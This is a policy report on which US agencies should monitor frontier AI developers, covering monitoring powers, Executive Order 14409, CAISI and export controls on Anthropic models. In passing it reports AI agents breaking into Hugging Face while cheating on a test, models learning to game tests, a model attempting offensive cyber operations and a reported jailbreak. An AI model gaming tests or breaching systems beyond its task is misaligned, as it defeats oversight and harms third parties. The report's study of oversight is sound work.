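# Government Monitoring of Private AI Developers: Which Body Should Hold the Powers, and What Prevents Their Abuse

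## What it means for a government to monitor AI developers

A government monitors AI developers when a public body gathers information about how private companies train their models, what the models can do, how well the companies guard them, and what has gone wrong. This report concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A public body's monitoring powers are the practical and legal means by which it gets this information, ranging from voluntary agreements to wiretaps. Most frontier developers are American, and in 2026 the White House, members of Congress and the companies disagreed publicly about which agency should hold these powers and how far they should reach.

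### The information gap

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) made an early and influential case for monitoring. Jess Whittlestone worked at Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic, one of the companies that governments would be monitoring. They argued that facial recognition and deepfakes had caught governments off guard because officials learned about AI by occasionally convening experts, which was too slow. They said governments, which track inflation and road traffic continuously, could track AI the same way. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how well a system performs a task, and monitoring as repeating that measurement over time to detect changes.

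They also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to release technology that harmed others. Policymakers would face unpleasant surprises and legislate in a hurry, and private funders would fund measurement schemes that suited commercial interests.

They proposed a mild form of monitoring. Officials would read published research, follow benchmarks and test products on sale. In a footnote, they limit governments to what "a standard customer could expect to get" and say they are not proposing privileged access to company secrets, though they accept elsewhere that some security work would need classified data or confidential exchanges with industry.

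That limit is hard to defend now, because much of what matters happens before there is a product to buy. In July 2026 OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Customers could not have foreseen this. Developers also have reasons to withhold information. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Governments also struggle to hire people who could interpret such information, because private pay can exceed official salaries by orders of magnitude, according to Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026). They add that a model may have capabilities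 that even its developers do not know about.

The prediction about hurried lawmaking has held up fairly well. In the same month as the Hugging Face attack, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* on a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The prediction about private measurement is harder to judge. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for evaluation work, and the two companies also run a joint business group. But Anthropic has also been discussing pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own funding.

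### From voluntary access to covert collection

A monitoring power is stronger the less it depends on the company's consent. Suppose, for example, that an official wants to find out whether a training run rewarded a model for cheating. In a training run, which often lasts weeks or months, a company adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, by passing data through it on thousands of chips. The company saves copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. One stage of the process is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards it for success.

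Voluntary access, the weakest power, lets officials test a model on terms the company has accepted. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed such agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of the Commerce Department, covering models before and after release (SC Media, *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*). Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 keeps access voluntary. The official in the example could run tests and might catch the finished model cheating, but would probably not learn which rewards had taught it to cheat. Companies can volunteer more. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer, for its pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But a company can refuse voluntary access or end it.

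A reporting duty is a form of compelled disclosure that obliges a company to send specified information to a public body. Winter and Bullock distinguish it from a transparency requirement, under which the company publishes information. Reports to government can include more sensitive detail. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers could report about current and upcoming training runs: architecture, computing power, data, human feedback, techniques and objectives, including the reward functions. Officials would know from such a report what the company believed it was rewarding.

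The United States came close to adopting a standing duty to report. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to put regular reporting into effect, but abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order. Winter and Bullock estimate that the duty would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months. That is a good argument that the burden was light, but it also suggests that the government might have learned little from the reports. In Europe, a main purpose of the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is to narrow the gap between what frontier companies know and what government knows, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. In both cases companies write the reports themselves, so the reports leave out anything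 the companies failed to notice.

A subpoena is a legally enforceable demand for documents or testimony. Regulators can use it to obtain material that was not written for them, such as an engineer's message warning colleagues that the model had learned to game its tests. Outside researchers rarely see such messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said of the assessors OpenAI admitted in November 2026 that "Nobody has access to internal Slack," the company's messaging system. However, subpoenas mostly uncover what has already happened, and the investigator has to know roughly what to ask for.

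Inspection puts people inside the company. Kolt and colleagues point to aviation regulators, who may conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and to financial regulators, who have privileged access to new products. An AI inspector could open a checkpoint from halfway through a training run, read the code that assigned rewards and ask the engineer responsible why it was written that way, while a resident evaluator would do this kind of work over months.

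The closest working examples in AI are private and voluntary. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors. METR may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement with the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's position, because banks cannot remove their inspectors, while Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary.

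OpenAI's version, announced a month later, shows how much depends on who sets the terms. Its assessors can receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo Research, another assessor, on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it selects the staff whom Apollo may interview. Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also stop it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI responds that no standards for such assessments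 exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. A legal power of inspection would take most of these choices away from the company.

The work would still be hard. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated heavily to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

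Covert collection, the strongest power, means obtaining information without the company's knowledge, by intercepting communications, recruiting an employee or breaking into a network. It could reveal what a developer is hiding, or what it has missed, such as a foreign spy service copying checkpoints during a training run. A company cannot contest a search it does not know about, so any check on this power must come from elsewhere. In the United States, the intelligence community does this work. Its agencies collect and analyse secret information under the Director of National Intelligence, and include the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also has a cybersecurity mission. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Director the lead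 in prioritising collection on foreign AI. US law restricts collection against American companies far more tightly than against foreign ones.

Much of the information these agencies hold is classified, meaning the government has formally restricted access to it because disclosure could damage national security. To see it, a person needs a work-related reason and a security clearance, which requires a background investigation. Classification protects the secrets developers share with the government, but it also limits who can check what officials do with them. The benchmark that helps decide which models Executive Order 14409 covers is classified, so outsiders cannot verify what the threshold is or whether officials apply it evenly.

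### Four functions that may or may not sit together

People tend to use "monitoring" to cover four different government jobs. The first is getting information from companies. The second is evaluating models, which means testing them and judging what the results imply, and requires specialist staff and computing power. The third is restricting release by delaying, limiting or forbidding a model's use. The fourth is buying AI systems and using them in government offices and the armed forces.

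In mid-2026, according to Horizon, the US government had spread these jobs across several agencies. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, evaluated models under voluntary agreements. The director of the NSA was responsible for deciding which models counted as "covered frontier models". Another part of Commerce had just helped restrict foreign access to one model through export controls. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, was a dominant buyer of military technology.

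Legislation could combine these powers in one agency. Under the American AI Security Act, a House bill introduced in November 2026, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30 more, and that the company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment, unless the government missed its deadline. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, but the NSA would collect the information, evaluate the models and hold much of the power to restrict them. The NSA is part of the Department of War, so the department that reviews models and largely controls their release would also be a customer for them.

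Combining functions in one agency can help findings reach officials who can act on them. Whittlestone and Clark worried about a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government" and produces findings nobody uses. An evaluator with no route to a decision-maker may be unable to stop a release it finds dangerous. But an agency with several functions can use one to pressure a company over another, for instance by holding up a safety review until the company accepts a contract.

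### How officials could abuse the powers

The main forms of abuse are these:

- Retaliation, in which officials punish a company for lawful speech or for bargaining hard.
- Favouritism, in which a friendly developer gets a quick and lenient review while its rival waits.
- Leaks of trade secrets, in which training methods or model weights pass from the agency to competitors or foreign spies.
- Surveillance of users, in which officials go through a developer to read people's conversations with its models.
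- Pressure on what models say, in which officials lean on a company to change a model's answers about politics or the government itself.
- Private use of early access, in which people who see a model before the public use it to gain money, office or an advantage over opponents.

Retaliation against developers is the least hypothetical risk. Winter and Bullock write that the Department of War appears to have abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for legal positions it took in a contract negotiation. Users face a risk of surveillance. US agencies already buy Americans' data from brokers without a warrant, and a developer's chat logs would be a richer source than most brokers can offer. The bill described in Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* would end these warrantless purchases.

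Winter and Bullock nevertheless regard information-gathering as a low-risk power that elected officials can keep in bounds through oversight. That seems right for a periodic report on a training run, but it is much less convincing for a resident inspector who can open user logs, or for an agency that also controls release. The oversight they have in mind for the United States also comes partly from the White House, so it would be little help if the pressure started there.

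### Who might hold them

Kolt and colleagues suggest four qualities to look for in an official body that receives developers' information: the ability to keep it secure, the competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to act on it, and enough independence to act impartially. Existing institutions differ widely in these qualities, and four kinds of body are under discussion as possible holders of the monitoring powers.

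Intelligence agencies, above all the NSA, already handle secrets and employ many of the government's best cyber specialists. A civilian technical agency would do the work outside the intelligence community. The American candidate is CAISI, and the draft bill described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* would establish it in statute and give it $100 million a year. A coordinating office would assemble and direct the work of other agencies but could not collect information from companies itself, rather like the central team that Whittlestone and Clark imagined at the hub of a network. The remaining option is a body independent of the government of the day. This could be a regulator whose leaders a minister or president cannot easily dismiss, or a set of independent verification organisations, which are private evaluators that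 check developers' safety claims under public rules. The same draft bill would use such organisations as auditors overseen by the Commerce Department, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026).

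## How the United States has divided monitoring among agencies since 2023

### The reporting duty of 2023 and its repeal

The first American attempt to require frontier developers to report to the government put the Commerce Department in charge. In July 2023 President Biden secured voluntary safety pledges from leading AI companies. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, has since said the White House recognised at the time that pledges "alone would not be enough" (Sanger, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, 2026).

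Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, legally required developers whose training runs passed a computing threshold to tell the government about their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The order did not let officials block a release. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information from companies.

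The Commerce Department both received developers' reports and tested models. Reporting was legally required, but testing stayed voluntary, under the AI Safety Institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Congress had never voted on it, so a new president could end it without Congress. The testing agreements remained in place, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not cover every frontier company or require anyone to publish the test results.

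### The dispute of spring 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company limited access to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested licensing models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The administration had campaigned against AI regulation, but it now wanted to examine models before their public release and had to decide which officials would do so.

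CAISI was the obvious candidate because it already had testers and agreements, but it was politically weak. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. On 5 May CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (AI Law Wiki, 2026), but the announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. The department did not explain why. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* cites a person familiar with the matter who said CAISI was told to take it down while the White House worked out its executive order. The agreements seem to have survived. After the order came out in June, CSIS still counted five developers with agreements, these three plus OpenAI and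 Anthropic.

The fight behind the deletion was over a plan to give the intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, describes Commerce officials fighting national security aides in what one insider called a "knife fight". A third contender was Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The Wall Street Journal judged the eventual order a win for him and for Bessent, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. These accounts rely on unnamed officials, who may have had a side in the fight, but they suggest that it extended beyond Commerce and the spy agencies, because the Treasury gained a leading role.

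Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he rejected the draft hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR says he reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed version allows 30. BGR also noted a smaller change relevant to the agencies' dispute over authority. The draft told the lead agencies to consult the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that houses CAISI. The signed order has them consult the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, through that director, which gives him or his office a consultative role but no power to decide.

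### What Executive Order 14409 assigns, and to whom

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3, which deals with access to models, divides the work as follows (CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of Homeland Security that protects civilian networks):

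| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmark and design the voluntary framework | Treasury; the Department of War, through the NSA director; Homeland Security, through the CISA director | The White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science and technology assistant; Commerce, through the NIST director |
| Set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | The NSA director | The National Cyber Director; the science and technology assistant; the CISA director; others in the Department of War |
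| Receive early access to a covered model | "The Federal Government" | Nobody named |
| Choose the trusted partners who see it next | The developer, with "the Federal Government" | Nobody named |

The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities," so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order.

Commerce has a say in how the benchmark works, but the NSA director is not required to consult it about the threshold. The order does not mention CAISI. Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer, told Axios that this absence would make people ask whether the government was shrinking or redefining the centre's role.

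The order is vaguer about individual models. It lets the NSA director decide where the threshold lies, and developers may "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model under development crosses it. BGR reads this as giving the NSA director the final decision. That is the natural reading, because an official who sets a secret threshold on a secret test will in practice decide which models cross it. Which agency leads is also open to interpretation. The order puts three departments jointly in charge of the benchmark and the framework, while the Congressional Research Service lists the NSA as lead on the benchmark and the Treasury as lead on the framework.

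The order allows the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get it before everyone else. News reports often describe this period as 30 days before public release, but the public may wait considerably longer than 30 days after the government first sees a model.

In return, developers are supposed to get protection for their secrets. The order calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, but leaves the framework to set them. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not sue under it if its training methods leaked from an agency. The Congressional Research Service warns that a federal store of model details and cyber-threat data would attract attackers.

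A disclaimer states that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This fits the administration's stated purpose of working with industry on security without "overly burdensome regulation". But the disclaimer limits only what officials can claim section 3 allows. It does not forbid them to restrict a model under another law. Section 5 expressly preserves departments' existing legal powers, and Commerce used one of them ten days later.

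Specialists doubted that the chosen agencies could do the work. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that CISA had lost a third of its staff and that the Treasury lacked the expertise to lead on AI risk across government. CSIS thought the order's mention of the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, put political judgement ahead of technical judgement. CSIS also thought the order might change little, because the five developers were already giving CAISI early access and would now just deal with more agencies. This was a fair reading of the text, but events soon made it outdated.

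### The halt to CAISI's publications

A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies implemented the order. CAISI could continue testing and share results within the government. Gizmodo, relaying the report, added that some officials complained that the order gave a new group a job CAISI was already doing.

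The White House replied that its AI policy was "a whole-of-government effort", which did not address the secrecy. The Journal linked the halt to growing fear that people would use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That fear is some reason to withhold detailed accounts of how a model breaks into systems, since they could help attackers. It is a weaker reason to withhold every review, including those of foreign models that anyone can download.

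The Republican senator Ted Budd made roughly that complaint in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science director. Budd (2026) pointed out that CAISI's published tests of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American firms avoid unsafe products. He did not object to the NSA's new role and praised its cyber expertise. He asked that the two bodies work together and that CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

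CAISI recovered part of its public role. In July it released a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose safeguards failed to stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In October it issued guidance with the NSA and CISA on what developers should do when AI agents act without instruction during training or testing (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). Its ten voluntary practices include notifying the government and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. This is close to the partnership Budd had asked for. But neither publication reports how an American frontier model performed.

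The recovery was incomplete even on Chinese models. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in these models, which it was supposed to study under Trump's AI Action Plan. Khanna (2026) also asked the Commerce Department to justify the turnover in CAISI's leadership. Chris Fall, who succeeded Burns, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

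CAISI still had no permanent leader in November. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered agencies to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let politics influence the findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre the attention and money it was short of.

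### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, to the public that week. Americans also lost access, presumably because Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality.

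The government apparently acted on a warning from another company. According to the Brennan Center, the company warned that foreign adversaries could exploit a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* identifies the company as Amazon and says it reported a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. If the loophole was as serious as officials believed, there was a case for acting fast, because the order's classified benchmark did not exist yet and waiting for it would have left the model available for weeks.

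Officials mostly did not follow the division of labour that Trump had signed ten days before. The order required only that Commerce be consulted, but Commerce took the formal decision because it held the legal power. CAISI, the part of Commerce with the technical expertise to judge the model, appears to have tested it days earlier, but any officials it briefed appear not to have changed course as a result. Transformer says that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence, and attributes the outcome to a "war of influence" among people the president listens to, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. It also repeats Politico's list of the officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos. The list includes Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick and several White House aides, but nobody from the NSA.

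The legal basis was doubtful. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But according to the Harvard Law Review, the Bureau had itself held that potential access to something that does not yet exist, such as an answer a model has not written, does not count as a release. Commerce might instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights belonged to a Biden-era rule that the Bureau rescinded in May 2025.

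The restriction was temporary, and it ended as it had begun, through pressure on Commerce from inside the administration. Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to reopen access, while Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for terms friendlier to industry. In July, The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reported that AI companies had restricted access for a time while they dealt with export controls and government reviews, then made their models more widely available.

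It is unclear whether officials also meant to punish Anthropic. The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms, but allies of the administration denied that the dispute had influenced the action. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* harshly criticizes the episode but concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

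### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 to the public. It showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and the government asked it to hold back. On 26 June OpenAI released the models only to a small group of partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with officials to make them generally available as fast as it could.

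Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says that the federal government had vetted them and that OpenAI agreed under pressure. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The delay had lasted twelve days.

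That is far less than the order's 30 days. But the framework for early access was not due until 1 August, so officials were deciding who could use a new model, and when, before they had finished writing the terms. CAISI was again only peripherally involved, according to Transformer.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials briefed a wider group of companies on the finished version. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it and that only participating companies would see the details.

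The order makes the benchmark and its results secret but has no provision for classifying the framework. An official explained to Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order does not require publication either, so the administration was within its rights to withhold the framework. There are also plausible reasons for some secrecy. For instance, the framework may describe how agencies store unreleased models, which could help someone steal them.

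These reasons do not apply to rules on who qualifies, how long a review lasts or how a company can challenge a decision. Keeping those rules private harms people outside AI companies too. Axios could not establish who would count as a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments could. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that companies without a briefing might have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read, although it expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way. The secrecy also favours companies that helped draft the rules, since they can plan their releases around them.

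Criticism came from libertarians as well as the left. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that when an evaluation is hidden, outsiders cannot tell whether a problem lies in the model or in how someone used it. The White House testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

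On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord with the White House, agreeing to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not said how it would check compliance. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. On 5 November the Justice Department added a task force aimed at foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters who might tamper with American AI, as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports.

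### Whether this became licensing in practice

Many critics say the administration built the licensing system it had promised not to build. The claim began among people who were not calling for more regulation. When Trump signed the order, a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendly to the technology industry, argued that its voluntary programme was really a compulsory approval scheme. In the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 release, he said events had proved him right.

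The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the argument at greatest length. It accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the government now sets a standard, decides who sees a model early and tells companies when they may release it. It also argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to any company that refused. It fears that a president could secretly use such a system to let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election as a "trusted partner" while shutting out the Democrats, or to hold up one company's model while clearing a rival's in which his family had invested. Its article presents both examples as hypotheticals.

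The administration's best defence is that the order does not create a licence, which is a permission without which an act is illegal. Just Security argues that the administration could not have created one without relying on an existing statute or getting Congress to pass a new one, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. The Congressional Research Service lists as a weakness of the scheme that major developers may decline to take part, an option that a real licensing system would not give them. The American AI Security Act, by contrast, would make reviews compulsory.

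The Brennan Center observes that developers could apparently release a model over the government's objections, but knew they might suffer legally and financially if they did. GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that these risks mattered. OpenAI had finished the model and planned a public launch, and its chief executive was openly unhappy about the delay, but the company still waited until officials were satisfied.

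The Anthropic case supports the critics less directly, because Commerce acted after the release, on a tip-off and under a law written for other purposes, rather than refusing a request for approval. But the case showed every other developer that the government could take a model away within days. Together, the two episodes make it reasonable to say that the administration had an informal veto over releases in the summer of 2026. They do not establish that every later model needed its consent, and outsiders have no good way to find out while the framework stays secret.

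For developers, an informal veto can be worse than a licence. An applicant for a licence normally knows the criteria, gets a decision and can appeal against it. Transformer called the Anthropic action "the worst version" of licensing because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The Center for American Progress wants the government to keep the power to restrict a dangerous model, but it wants Congress to grant that power openly and for limited periods, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn a restriction, whichever law the president relies on.

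## The case for giving the powers to intelligence agencies

Supporters of an intelligence role mainly worry that a foreign government will steal a frontier model or use one to attack the United States. Suppose the NSA intercepts messages in which a foreign hacking unit discusses a password stolen from an engineer at an American developer. The company might not discover the theft until the unit had used the password. The NSA could warn cleared staff at the company, who would lock the account. The agency could then watch for the unit's next attempt. A civilian testing centre such as CAISI could not do this, because it does not collect intelligence.

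### What the agencies can offer

The threat is real enough that Congress has held hearings on it. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. This is a reason to strengthen the agencies' work on AI, but the officials were also admitting that the agencies have been falling behind at a job they already have.

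A developer's most valuable secret is its model weights. A spy who copies them gets the model without paying to train it, and can then train away its safeguards. The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, would direct the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center to write a "playbook" for defending AI technology against theft. According to PYMNTS, the playbook would cover protecting weights, controlling network access, guarding against disloyal insiders and countering espionage.

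The NSA also has secure buildings, classified networks and thousands of staff with clearances, which would help it protect detailed test reports as well as models. According to MeriTalk, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the clearances to replace government reviews. His point about capacity is harder to answer than his point about clearances, which is a little circular because the government decides whom to clear.

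The NSA's record of keeping secrets is mixed. Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied a huge store of its documents in 2013, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing its hacking tools in 2016. The NSA would probably still guard a model better than a small civilian office would, but developers would be wrong to assume that their weights were safe there.

The agencies' best qualification is their expertise in breaking into other people's computer systems. A model may score well on a test by breaking into a simplified, undefended network. People who attack defended networks for a living can better judge whether the same model could break into a bank's network.

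Early access also gives the government a head start on defence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and cyberdefence, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). NSA analysts used one such model, Anthropic's Mythos, to look for weaknesses in classified American networks until the administration made the company pull it back in June, according to The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where’s Congress?* But Himes also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role in AI policy. His argument supports letting the NSA see models early, which is a much smaller power than deciding when the public may have them.

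The need for early knowledge is also an argument for giving early access to agencies other than the NSA. Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, said the federal government "cannot be the last to understand" what these models can do. In the transcript that Hendrix (2026) published in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, Ogles looks to CISA, the civilian cyber agency, to turn early access into practical advice for companies that run critical infrastructure.

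CISA is in poor shape to do that. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that CISA had already lost a third of its staff when a 75-day shutdown of its parent department sent the rest home. The NSA looks like the obvious choice partly because the government has weakened CISA. Congress could reverse that. CISA plans to hire more than 300 people, and in November Senate appropriators proposed over $60 million to fill critical posts.

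The intelligence agencies also have gaps. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) describes a secret request for the advanced chips that the agencies need to make full use of the latest models. The money would help them run serious evaluations, which take a lot of computing power, but the request suggests that in May 2026 they were still some way from doing so at scale.

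### The American AI Security Act

On 10 November 2026, Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, the fullest design so far for putting an intelligence agency in charge of monitoring developers. Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA. He thought Executive Order 14409 was a step in the right direction, but said in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that it "lacks real teeth" because it is voluntary. He said Anthropic had cooperated over Mythos, but the country could not count on every developer to do the same.

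The NSA would review a covered model before its developer first released it, and again before the developer deployed a substantially modified version. The agency would get the developer's information on training, safety tests and deployment plans, along with what New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes as "full access" to the model. NSA reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

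The NSA could extend its 30-day review only once. If a review began on 1 March, it would have to end by 31 March, or by 30 April with the extension. If the NSA finished in time and recommended stronger safeguards against requests to write malware, the developer would generally have to add them before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

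The last rule is the best part of the design, because it makes the government bear the consequences of its own delays. Officials could not hold up a release indefinitely by never finishing their review. However, a review team that was running out of time might protect itself by recommending every safeguard it could think of, and the developer would generally have to adopt them all before it could sell its product. Much would depend on whether the company could contest a recommendation, and before whom.

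The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Department of War, the NSA and other officials. It would presumably have to define which models are covered and which changes are substantial. If the rules were too broad, a company that discovered a dangerous loophole in its model might have to wait weeks for permission to release a fix. But Commerce would have little say over individual models.

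The Act also gives the NSA work outside its specialism. The agency's knowledge of hacking is a good reason to let it test a model's hacking skills, but it is little evidence that the agency can tell whether a model would help someone culture a pathogen. For that, the NSA would have to hire biologists or borrow them from other agencies, which a civilian evaluator could also do.

Another weakness is that a review that starts when a company is ready to release a model would come too late to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face attack, unless the regulations treated the company's internal use of the model as deployment.

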